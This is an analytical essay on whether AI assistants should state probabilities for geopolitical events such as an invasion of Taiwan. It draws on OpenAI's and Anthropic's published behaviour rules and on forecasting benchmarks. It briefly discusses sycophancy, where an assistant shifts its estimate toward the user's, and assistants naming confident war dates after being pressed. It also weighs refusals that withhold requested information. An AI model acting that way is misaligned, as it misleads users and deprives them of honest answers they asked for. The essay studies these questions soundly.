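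Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that even a range implies a single number. If estimates of 40% and 80% seem equally credible, the overall chance is 60%, as it would be for someone drawing from one of two urns with those odds without knowing which urn it was. If the higher estimate is twice as credible, the overall chance is 67%. Someone who acts as though the chance were lower has given extra weight to the low estimate without a reason.

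The betting argument applies to whoever has to act, such as the electronics firm deciding whether to buy extra chips. It gives the firm a reason to arrive at a number, but it does not show that the assistant the firm consults must supply one, because the assistant is not making the bet.

Some philosophers deny that the strength of a person's belief must be a single number. They represent it by a set of probabilities, which in simple cases amounts to a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. An ordinary Bayesian may give both a 50% chance of heads. On the alternative view, the first coin gets 50% and the second gets the whole range from 0 to 100%, which makes the lack of evidence visible.

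Suppose someone thinks the evidence rules out a chance of an invasion of Taiwan below 3% or above 15% but favors no number in between. Given a ticket that pays $100 if the invasion happens, this person would buy it for less than $3 and sell it for more than $15. Between those prices, the person might do neither. The urn test can force a choice even there, but the philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that someone forced to name a number may have no reason for it.

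A range can still guide a decision. The electronics firm's threshold is 4%, so a range of 5% to 15% is enough to justify the purchase. If the range is 3% to 15%, the firm learns that the evidence does not settle whether to buy.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, attacks this approach with two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, offered one right after the other:

| Bet | Rain | No rain |
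|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

A person with a single probability finds bet A attractive if that probability is below 60% and bet B attractive if it is above 40%, so they will always accept at least one. A person whose range runs from 10% to 80% could regard each bet as optional and refuse both, giving up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga considers that irrational. Requiring this person to bet according to the middle of the range, 45%, would prevent the mistake but make the range pointless.

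In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply to Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga has since acknowledged that at least one decision rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets. His argument therefore does not rule out ranges, though philosophers still disagree about how people should act on them.

A more practical drawback for an AI assistant is that ranges are hard to grade. The Brier score rewards an honest probability, but mathematicians have proved that no single-number score can do quite the same for ranges. An assistant could also avoid looking wrong by making its ranges very wide. The widest range, 0 to 100%, is useless, and ordinary evidence would never narrow it under the standard rules for updating beliefs.

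*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes keeping the probability and adding two figures, Belief and Plausibility. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. Belief, the evidence in favor of a star, is only 1/6, because you know of one star among six sides. Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to your ignorance of the three unseen sides.

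Lohn calculates the probability of an event by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence for and against it. An 8% chance of war could therefore come from 0.08 for and 0.92 against, with nothing left unknown, or from 0.008 for and 0.092 against, with the remaining 0.9 being ignorance. A user would want to know which an assistant meant. Lohn writes about AI catastrophe, where he believes ignorance is the main problem, but even there he recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, along with the strength of the evidence on each side. The debate about unquantifiable events thus gives an assistant a strong reason to disclose how thin its evidence is, but a much weaker reason to refuse to give any number, at least for forecasts over a year or two.

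### How an assistant differs from a columnist

When a columnist predicts a war, readers can look up the columnist's earlier predictions and find a rival who disagrees. Obama knew even more about the advisers who gave him estimates during the hunt for bin Laden. He could discount the estimate from the red team, which had been told to be skeptical, and the one from the search leader, who might have become too hopeful after years of searching. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend weighting estimates this way, according to each adviser's assumptions, information and methods.

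A user who gets an estimate of 8% from an assistant has little basis for judging it. No second adviser is there to challenge the number, and the answer often omits the assumptions behind it. The user can ask for the case against the estimate, but the same model will write it. Outside critics do not see the private conversation, so they cannot correct it as they could a newspaper column. Because millions of people consult a few models, an error can also reach far more people than a columnist's would, at about the same time.

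People may also trust a percentage more than they should. Narayanan and Kapoor note that because numbers usually come from some grounded method, people trust a numerical guess more than a verbal one. People may also misjudge a number's size. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

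Keynes wrote that people who know their own judgment about the future is worthless copy the majority, who may be better informed. He called the result a "conventional judgment". It can collapse suddenly because so little supports it. An assistant's estimate could become a convention of this kind. Commentators might repeat it until it seemed to have wide independent support, even though they had all taken it from the same model.

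This argument overrates columnists. Few of them give percentages, and hardly anyone scores their predictions. Readers can also ask an assistant what it assumed and what would change its estimate, which they can't do with a column. If the assistant declines to give an estimate, the user may turn to a pundit who is much more confident and no more accurate. Publishing assistants' track records would remove part of the difference between them and columnists. An independent second opinion would be harder to provide, because another company's assistant has probably learned from much of the same material.

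### Reasons or a conclusion

Someone who asks about Taiwan may want to understand the danger as well as know how large it is. If the assistant explains the difficulty of landing an army, the state of China's forces and the importance of Taiwan's 2028 election, the user can question each point and form a judgment. If the assistant leads with 8%, the user may adopt the figure and think no further. People who value this kind of autonomy would rather have users reason for themselves, even if some end up with a less accurate estimate.

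Reasons are also easier than a number alone to combine with what the user already knows. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Averaging them gives 35%, but both discoveries point toward war, so the combined estimate should be higher than either. If the discoveries are otherwise unrelated, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives 84%. Someone who hears only the two percentages cannot work this out. Similarly, a firm that has just learned of insurers withdrawing from the Taiwan Strait cannot properly adjust an assistant's 8% estimate unless it knows whether the assistant had already taken the withdrawal into account.

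This is a good argument for giving reasons, but it only partly supports leaving out the number. Intelligence agencies also try not to make leaders' decisions for them, but they still regard a probability as information. Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts overstep when they shade an estimate to encourage a particular policy. They also blame the confusion over bin Laden on advisers who left the president to combine their estimates himself, a task he had no training in. An assistant that lists twelve considerations and stops leaves its user in a similar position. It may still influence the user through the considerations it selects and their order.

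The case for withholding a number is stronger when the user hasn't asked for one. If someone requests background on Taiwan, an unrequested percentage could cut their thinking short. But if they have read the background and then ask for a percentage, refusing to give one overrides their choice, even if the refusal is meant to protect their ability to choose.

### Whose view the number is

Sherman Kent wanted intelligence agencies to take responsibility for their judgments, but it is much less clear who is responsible for an assistant's estimate. If an assistant puts the chance of war at 8%, nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has reviewed that figure, and the same model might produce 5% on another run. Still, a newspaper could report that ChatGPT expects no war, and readers in Beijing or Taipei might take this as the view of a powerful American company.

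That company would have its own interests in the matter. AI companies depend heavily on chips made in Taiwan, and some sell their services to governments. Banks that publish estimates of political risk have interests too, but their clients generally know they are reading a bank's opinion. A general-purpose assistant is closer to a public librarian, who will find a reader the best books on Taiwan without predicting an invasion. A company might reasonably want its assistant to keep to that role on questions of war and peace, even if it could forecast well.

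Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy offers limited support for withholding a number. They hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain any probability it relies on. A ministry that acted on an assistant's 8% estimate would owe the public an explanation, but a company that only states the estimate restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

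A company may also withhold estimates just to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can check for that motive by seeing whether its assistant treats similar questions alike. If the assistant readily estimates the chance of a coup in a small, poor country but declines when the question involves China or the United States, commercial caution is the more likely motive.

### If the forecasts were excellent

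If an assistant had a public ten-year record of several thousand geopolitical forecasts, well calibrated and more accurate than those of superforecasters, Keynes's objection would lose most of its force for the kinds of question in the record. The record would supply the basis for calculation that he thought was missing. His objection would still apply to events unlike any in the record, and to deadlines much further off than those it covered.

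The comparison with columnists would also weaken, because the assistant would have a visible track record. The user would still rely on a single adviser with no rival. That would matter less often, but when the assistant made a serious mistake, fewer people would be looking for it.

The concern about autonomy would remain, and might grow, since users would have better reason to accept the number without thinking. How much this matters depends on why they asked. The electronics firm wants to make the right purchase and loses little by relying on a superb forecaster. A voter deciding whether the United States should promise to defend Taiwan needs to understand what such a promise might do, and a single probability of war is not enough for that.

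Even if the assistant's forecasts were accurate, the argument that a company's product should not announce a view on war would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the forecasts being poor. Accuracy would strengthen the argument in one respect, because governments and investors would watch the company's number closely and their reactions could affect the event. But withholding the number would also do more harm. If the assistant could reliably tell that the chance of war had risen to 30%, the company's silence would deprive families in Taipei of a warning they could have used to decide whether to leave.

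## Positions in between and what AI companies' published rules say

There are several options between always giving a number and never giving one. An assistant could give a percentage only when the user asks for one, for example, or report a market's figure instead of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how ChatGPT and Claude should behave. Both companies take in-between positions, though their documents leave much of the Taiwan question open.

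### OpenAI's rule on percentages

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 lists "predictions of future states" among the causes of uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wants the assistant to express its uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages unless the user or the developer (a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models) explicitly asks for them.

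An assistant should therefore give a percentage to someone who asks for the percentage chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027, but not to someone who asks for background on Taiwan. "How likely is a war over Taiwan?" is harder to classify, because both "unlikely" and "about 8%" answer it. The rule is also only a guideline, the weakest of the Spec's five levels of instruction, and context can override it without an explicit request. For example, a user who has just been working out the cost of extra chip stocks has implicitly asked for a number.

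The rule may not apply to forecasts. Most of its examples are questions that already have an answer, such as the population of Paraguay, where a percentage would describe the assistant's doubt about its answer, whereas someone who asks how likely a war is wants a probability as the answer. On that reading, the relevant guidance is OpenAI's instruction for uncertain quantities, which is to use round numbers, words like "about" and, where suitable, a range. For example, the assistant may say that 100 to 150 large animal species died out in the last ice age, but not that 127 did. By the same standard, it could give a forecast of "about 8%" but not "8.3%".

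OpenAI also ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, declining to answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking fits probability forecasts poorly, because an estimate of 8% is neither right nor wrong, whether or not the event happens by the deadline.

OpenAI's ranking can reward overconfidence when the answer is a plain yes or no. Suppose a right answer earns 2 points if confident and 1 if hedged, no answer earns 0, and a hedged wrong answer loses 1. If the chance of an invasion is 8%, a hedged "no" earns 0.84 points on average. A confident "no" earns more on average if a confident wrong answer loses fewer than 12.5 points. OpenAI gives the order of the outcomes but not the size of the penalties, though it asks for more caution when the stakes are high. The Brier score avoids this problem because forecasters who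 believe the chance is 8% get their best expected score by reporting 8%.

### What OpenAI counts as evasion

An assistant that refuses to discuss Taiwan breaks another guideline. OpenAI calls refusal to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". In one of its examples, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the assistant should describe the 1989 massacre rather than change the subject or talk blandly about the square's cultural importance. But an assistant can discuss Taiwan by explaining the military balance and Taiwan's politics without giving a percentage, so this guideline does not require a number.

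OpenAI's worked example about a company takeover comes closer to forecasting. A user asks why one firm wants to buy another. OpenAI rejects the reply that it is hard to say and "all just speculation", and prefers one that goes through the reported and possible motives. By that standard, "nobody can predict a war" is a poor answer. But in another example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and OpenAI approves of a reply that the assistant can't predict this. The takeover seems the better parallel for a question about Taiwan, because governments, traders and scholars have published a great deal about Beijing's intentions, while the assistant knows almost nothing about the girlfriend.

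OpenAI generally wants the assistant to describe laws and viewpoints on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance. Whether the United States should defend Taiwan is a similar question. The likelihood of an invasion looks more like a factual question, on which the assistant should follow the evidence, although people who suspect that giving a number means taking a side would disagree.

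If a user presses the assistant to pick a side, it should add that its answer does not necessarily reflect its developer's view. The same reminder beside a percentage would help with the worry that newspapers will report ChatGPT's estimate as the position of a powerful American company, though headlines would probably leave the reminder out.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, removing outdated guidance for an earlier generation of models and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the rule on percentages, but either edit could have changed that rule, so the October 2025 wording may no longer be current.

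In March 2026 OpenAI also described the Spec as a target for its models' behavior and did not claim that they already met it perfectly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, graded by another OpenAI model. GPT-4o followed the Spec in 72% of them and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations covered 225 separate points, with fewer than three conversations per point on average. That is too few to show how reliably ChatGPT follows any single rule, such as the one on percentages.

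### Anthropic on vagueness and influence

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when this means disagreeing with official bodies. So if the evidence pointed to a much higher risk of conflict over Taiwan than US officials suggest, Claude should not play that down. This does not require Claude to give a number, since "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out" can also be an honest summary of the evidence.

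The passage on "epistemic cowardice" gives more support to people who want numbers. Anthropic uses the term for deliberately vague or noncommittal answers meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. Claude would break this rule if it replied that "tensions remain high" to stay out of trouble, but not if it gave the same reply because it had no better-founded view. Someone who sees only the reply can't tell which reason Claude had.

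Anthropic allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself, as long as it does not pretend to be giving its best answer when it is holding back. Claude can therefore honestly say "I'd rather not put a number on this," but it may be dishonest if it presents a vague paragraph as its assessment. Anthropic also says Claude should never treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, so Claude needs a reason to decline.

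One possible reason is Claude's reach. Anthropic says that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to avoid excessive dependence on AI and a "homogenization of views", though Claude may still share its views. Giving an estimate to someone who asked for one is hardly promotion, but adding an unrequested "8%" to an answer about chip exports might be.

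In Anthropic's example of a medical patient, how much Claude should say also depends on what the person wants to know. Someone with a serious diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing the odds that a treatment will work, and Claude may have to gently find out how much to tell them. A parent in Taipei who asks how to prepare for an emergency could be in a similar position. The example is a reason to wait until someone asks for odds before giving them, but not a reason to refuse the request.

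Anthropic does not object to people relying on AI as they would on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust depends on how reliable the source is. Users can hardly judge how reliable Claude's war forecasts are unless someone publishes how accurate its past ones have been.

Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same one and choose the best reply for all of them. Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, but the exercise also works for a question about how likely a war over Taiwan is. Most of the 1,000 people asking that have probably just read the news. Some are students, a few buy parts from Taiwanese factories or have family on the island, and one or two may be journalists looking for a headline. A short explanation would satisfy most of them, but the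 buyers and the families need an estimate that fits their situation. A reply that explains first and then offers a number comes closest to serving everyone.

Anthropic also places a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before each conversation in its apps. The version of 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), tells Claude to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and to add no verdict of its own on what is "genuinely contested". Reading the second instruction as a ban on giving a probability of war would be a stretch, because it comes from a passage about politicians, candidates and parties, and the prompt does not mention forecasts. The prompt also lets Claude turn down requests for one-word answers on contested issues, so Claude could refuse to give a bare "8%" and instead give the figure with its reasons.

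The public rules are incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared successive versions of Claude's system prompts and concluded that Anthropic leaves important parts unpublished. According to an answer he got from Claude Fable 5.1, the missing parts include instructions on web search and citation, which could affect how Claude reports a prediction market's price.

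Google gives much less detail. It tells Gemini users that on potentially divisive topics they will probably want a balanced presentation of several views, unless they have asked for a particular one. Anthropic wrote in April 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections, that answers on political topics should help people reach their own conclusions. On Taiwan, either aim could lead an assistant to present several published forecasts side by side. But balance works differently for forecasts than for opinions. If most serious forecasts of an invasion lie between 5% and 15%, giving equal space to a commentator who is certain of war would mislead the user. OpenAI's version of the principle handles this better because it asks the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it.

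### What assistants did under pressure

Assistants may drop their caution when a user keeps pushing. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to name the day on which the United States would attack Iran, then pressed each of them to narrow its answer. One refused at first but then answered. Later answers had longer caveats but still gave dates. According to *xAI’s Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026), Grok gave 28 February, ChatGPT 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March.

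The Jerusalem Post had asked four AI assistants, including Grok, to name the day of a strike on Iran, but had not asked for a probability. The United States and Israel struck on 28 February, and the newspaper reported that within minutes people online were saying Grok had "predicted" the date. But the four assistants had between them named seven of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March, so after a strike on almost any day in that period, one of them would have seemed to have predicted it. If Grok had called 28 February the most likely day and given it a 15% chance, readers would have had a much better idea of how much to trust the guess. If a company discourages percentages, its assistant may give confident dates instead.

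In an undated test by Opper, an AI vendor, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro both declined to predict when the Iran war would end. Grok answered that there was no such war, only some recent strikes. If Opper ran the test after February 2026, Grok's information was out of date, and any probability based on it would have been too. An assistant that estimates the chance of a war should therefore mention how recent its information is. The questions in both tests were about dates, so the results are weak evidence of how assistants answer someone who asks how likely a war over Taiwan is.

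### A number on request, or a range

Waiting until the user asks for a percentage follows OpenAI's rule most closely and also fits Anthropic's example of the patient. This favors people who know to ask, but offering one at the end of the reply removes most of their advantage. An assistant might answer the question "How likely is a war over Taiwan?" as follows.

> *Illustration:* I think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the next year is unlikely. Landing an army on a defended coast is very hard, and US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China had no plan to invade in 2027. A blockade or a deadly clash at sea is more likely than a landing, and the danger may grow after Taiwan's 2028 election. I can give you a rough percentage if you tell me which of these events you mean and by what date.

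The last sentence offers a number, and a user who specifies the event and the deadline will get a far more useful estimate. A user who stops reading at "unlikely" still has to guess what the word means.

A range such as 5% to 15% shows that the estimate is rough. What else the user can learn from it depends on how it was produced. If the product runs the model ten times and reports the lowest and highest answers, the range measures how much the model's answers vary from run to run. All ten could be close together and still be wrong, because they come from the same training and often the same news articles. The assistant could instead estimate the probability under different assumptions, such as which past conflicts to count. The user would learn more from that range, but it takes longer to produce and explain.

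Because ranges are hard to score, an assistant could add a central estimate, as in "about 8%, though I can see a case for anything from 5% to 15%". Researchers can then score the 8% in the usual way.

### Someone else's number

An assistant that reports published forecasts instead of giving its own lets users check them and avoids associating its developer with a prediction of war.

> *Illustration:* On 29 July 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a Chinese offensive to take any inhabited part of Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 13%. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave 10% to a narrower event, a deployment of at least 1,000 troops to take the main island before 2028. Unnamed US officials called an invasion before 2028 "increasingly unlikely" this autumn but gave no number. All of these forecasts are at least two months old, and none is about a blockade.

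The assistant gives no estimate of its own in this reply, but its choice of sources still affects how great the danger looks. It could have made the danger look greater by citing Metaculus's 40% forecast for a full-scale blockade before 2030.

The approach works only where someone has already forecast the event the user asks about. If the user wants the chance of an invasion in the next twelve months and the existing forecast has a different deadline, the assistant has to adjust the figure. If it does this by assuming that the risk is the same every year, the result is partly its own estimate, and it should tell the user so.

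Reported figures may also become less independent over time. If traders start asking AI assistants what to bet on, market prices will partly reflect the assistants' own forecasts. A user who then saw an assistant and a market agree would treat the agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

### The user's estimate first

An assistant could also ask users for their own estimate before giving a figure. In a milder version among OpenAI's examples, a balanced answer about affirmative action ends by asking for the user's view. A user who says 30% and then hears 8% has a reason to find out why the two differ. Perhaps the user was thinking of a blockade, or knows that a shipping insurer has just pulled out of the strait. An app that saved these estimates could later show users how well calibrated they had been.

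The method has drawbacks. A purchasing manager in a hurry will find the question annoying, and a person with no opinion may make up a number and then become attached to it. The assistant may also shift its own estimate toward the user's, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI tells its models not to change their stance just to agree with the user. The surest safeguard would be for the model to form its estimate before it sees the user's. The method also assumes that people who commit to a guess first rely less on the AI afterward, and only experiments can show whether they do.

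### Estimates under different conditions

Instead of one probability, the assistant can give several, each of which depends on something else happening. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

> *Illustration:* I'd put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2030 at about 9% if Taiwan's governing party wins again in 2028, and about 3% if it loses. I think the election could go either way, so my overall estimate is about 6%.

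The overall figure is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each election result. A user who gives the governing party an 80% chance of winning can use that instead of the assistant's even odds and get 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 3% = 7.8%. People who disagree about Taiwanese politics can therefore use the same answer. But they have more numbers to follow, each based on less evidence, and only one of the two conditional estimates can be scored.

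Conditional estimates are easy to mistake for estimates of cause and effect. Suppose a user asks how likely an invasion is with and without an American promise to defend Taiwan. Imagine that relations are tense in 30% of possible futures and calm in the rest, and that Washington makes the promise in 80% of the tense futures but only 10% of the calm ones.

| Chance of invasion | Tense futures | Calm futures | All futures |
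|---|---|---|---|
| With an American promise | 5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Without one | 10% | 1% | 1.8% |

In this example, the promise halves the risk whether relations are tense or calm. But an invasion is more than twice as likely in futures with a promise as in futures without one, because Washington mostly makes the promise when the danger is already high. An assistant that answered "4% with a promise and 1.8% without" would be forecasting accurately, but a voter could easily conclude that the promise causes wars. The assistant should explain whether its figures are forecasts or estimates of the policy's effect, which are much harder to make.

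### A separate forecasting mode

A company could keep its AI's own estimates out of ordinary chats and offer them in a separate mode that users choose to open. Users would enter an event and a deadline, and the mode would work like a specialized forecasting system. The company would store each forecast and later publish how it turned out. OpenAI's rule allows this, since a developer can ask for percentages throughout. Users could also base their trust on the published record, as Anthropic wants.

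It would be slower and more expensive than a chat. Many people would keep asking the ordinary assistant, so the company would still have to decide what that assistant should say.

A useful record also requires many forecasts. Suppose users want to know whether events that the model rates at 10% happen 10% of the time rather than 15%. With n unrelated forecasts, the observed share typically differs from the true one by about √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), which is 3 percentage points for 100 forecasts and 2.5 for 144. A gap of 5 points therefore stands out clearly from chance only after roughly 150 forecasts at the 10% level alone.

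New models also arrive quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so a forecasting record for a single model would consist mostly of questions that resolve within weeks or months. The company could instead keep one record across all its models, which would show users how good its forecasts had been over the years but not how good the newest model was.

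## How accurate AI forecasts are on geopolitical questions

The closest evidence on how accurately AI assistants forecast wars comes from tests of forecasting systems and of the models behind the assistants. The best systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on sets of mostly short-term questions across mixed topics. Tests on geopolitical questions alone have small samples and inconsistent results. Events like an invasion of Taiwan are so rare that a track record of forecasting them can reveal only large errors.

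### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters. Its organizers keep adding new questions about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, describes two types of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled in with published data, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of armed conflict. Market questions come from forecasting sites, including Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold, and cover whatever people are forecasting there.

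Each round has 250 questions of each type, according to a reanalysis by the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. For the market questions, forecasters also see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due.

Raw Brier scores, the average squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes, are unfair to forecasters who happened to get hard questions. On market questions, ForecastBench therefore subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions, and 57 of the market questions among them have since resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on these and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative score means they beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well its forecasters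 did on them. The two types count equally toward the overall score.

ForecastBench publishes the results as an index, on which a perfect score is 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. Comparing index scores from different dates can mislead, because the conversion to the index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. The pool became harder between April and August 2026, and the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their two-year-old forecasts had not changed.

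### Level with superforecasters from 2024

In the July post, the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for the top system (from Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05.

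A small or noisy sample can produce a high p-value, so a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters, with an adjusted score of −0.0220. But its 95% interval (−0.040 to −0.006) largely overlaps the superforecasters' interval (−0.035 to −0.002). The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

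The superforecasters and the current systems also answered different questions, up to two years apart. The difficulty adjustment is meant to correct for this, but the institute warns that it becomes less reliable with time. The institute has announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026. Until the questions in that round resolve, the claim of parity depends on human forecasts from July 2024.

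One possible flaw in the adjustment turned out to be minor. Dominus found that forecasters in general do better against the market when its price is near 50%, so a forecaster who got many such questions would seem more skilled than they are. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the institute's post eight days later. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people forecast each question, while even a small job for a client involves 16 or more. ForecastBench may therefore understate the accuracy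 of the forecasts a paying client would get.

The company's objection to the questions matters more for Taiwan. It says few of them resemble the "novel geopolitical scenarios" its clients ask about, where data are scarce. It cites market questions on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute argued in its July post that market questions test human-like skill better than dataset questions do, because they often require judgment about one-off events. The two positions are compatible. Some market questions are about geopolitics, but the published score averages them with questions about football and the weather.

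The questions that have resolved so far tend to have short deadlines. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the answer nearly certain. A question about an invasion of Taiwan by 2030 would also have a fairly low price, but nobody can score it for years.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries, which is needed because, with so many entries, a few would beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the market on an uncorrected test, which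 is fair evidence for them because other people had singled them out in advance. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices.

ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the leading systems, scored 51.5 on the index without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Without the price, the models did barely better than answering 50% every time, but an assistant's own estimate matters most when there is no price to copy.

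According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared forecasts of US interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI matched the market's accuracy, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. An assistant that finds Polymarket's price for a Taiwan invasion will probably give a similar estimate. That estimate may be good, but the user could have looked up the price.

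Good Judgment would lose business if AI forecasts were as good as its own. Several of the leading AI systems are also commercial, so their makers would benefit if AI forecasts were that good.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The review *AI forecasting in 2026* recommends testing AI forecasters in live tournaments, where nobody can know the outcomes yet, over testing them on questions that have already resolved. Metaculus runs such tournaments for automated forecasting systems, which it calls bots, and has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

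Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions from early 2026. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could easily be chance (p = 0.247). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. These averages mean that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was roughly 18% lower than the professionals' in 2025 and 1% lower in 2026. Good Judgment's remark in July 2026 that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" was therefore out of date.

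Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. On the 63 yes-or-no questions, the bot team averaged −2.51, a slightly larger deficit, but that sample is small. The questions all resolved by May 2026 and covered 17 categories, from geopolitics to cryptocurrencies. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. Because geopolitics was only one category, either side could be much better at it without changing the average much.

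Humans and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, whose questions have included whether the United States would attack Iran. In the spring 2026 cup, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's article on Astral Codex Ten. He guesses that bots are very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better in everything else. He also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits accuracy and good human forecasters have nearly reached that limit.

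Two AI systems gave estimates close to a human superforecaster's on Alexander's question about colds, but this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, since all three may have relied on the same facts about the viruses. Alexander also reports that one founder's bot turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This is better evidence of skill, because a trader profits only by being right when the market price is wrong, though founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed, because a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week that few people have studied. A closely watched market, such as Polymarket's on Taiwan, has fewer easy mistakes to exploit.

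### Forecasts during the Iran war

The Iran war began after the training data of several leading models ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the war to test five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash. The study chose 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March and posed 42 questions about what would happen next, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It gave the models news articles published before each turning point and asked for an analysis and a probability.

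The score was 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster would get 1, and one who always said 50% would get 0.5.

| Subject of the questions | Average score of the five models |
|---|---|
| Energy supplies, prices and shipping | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and first retaliation | 0.74 |
| Escalation and new participants | 0.67 |
| Leadership and diplomatic signals | 0.67 |

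The researchers conclude that models are better at tracing economic consequences than at reading ambiguous intentions. A model can work out that gas prices will rise if Qatar stops production, but it has much less to go on when it estimates whether a new leader will negotiate. For Taiwan, the economic damage from a blockade is easier to forecast than whether Beijing will order one.

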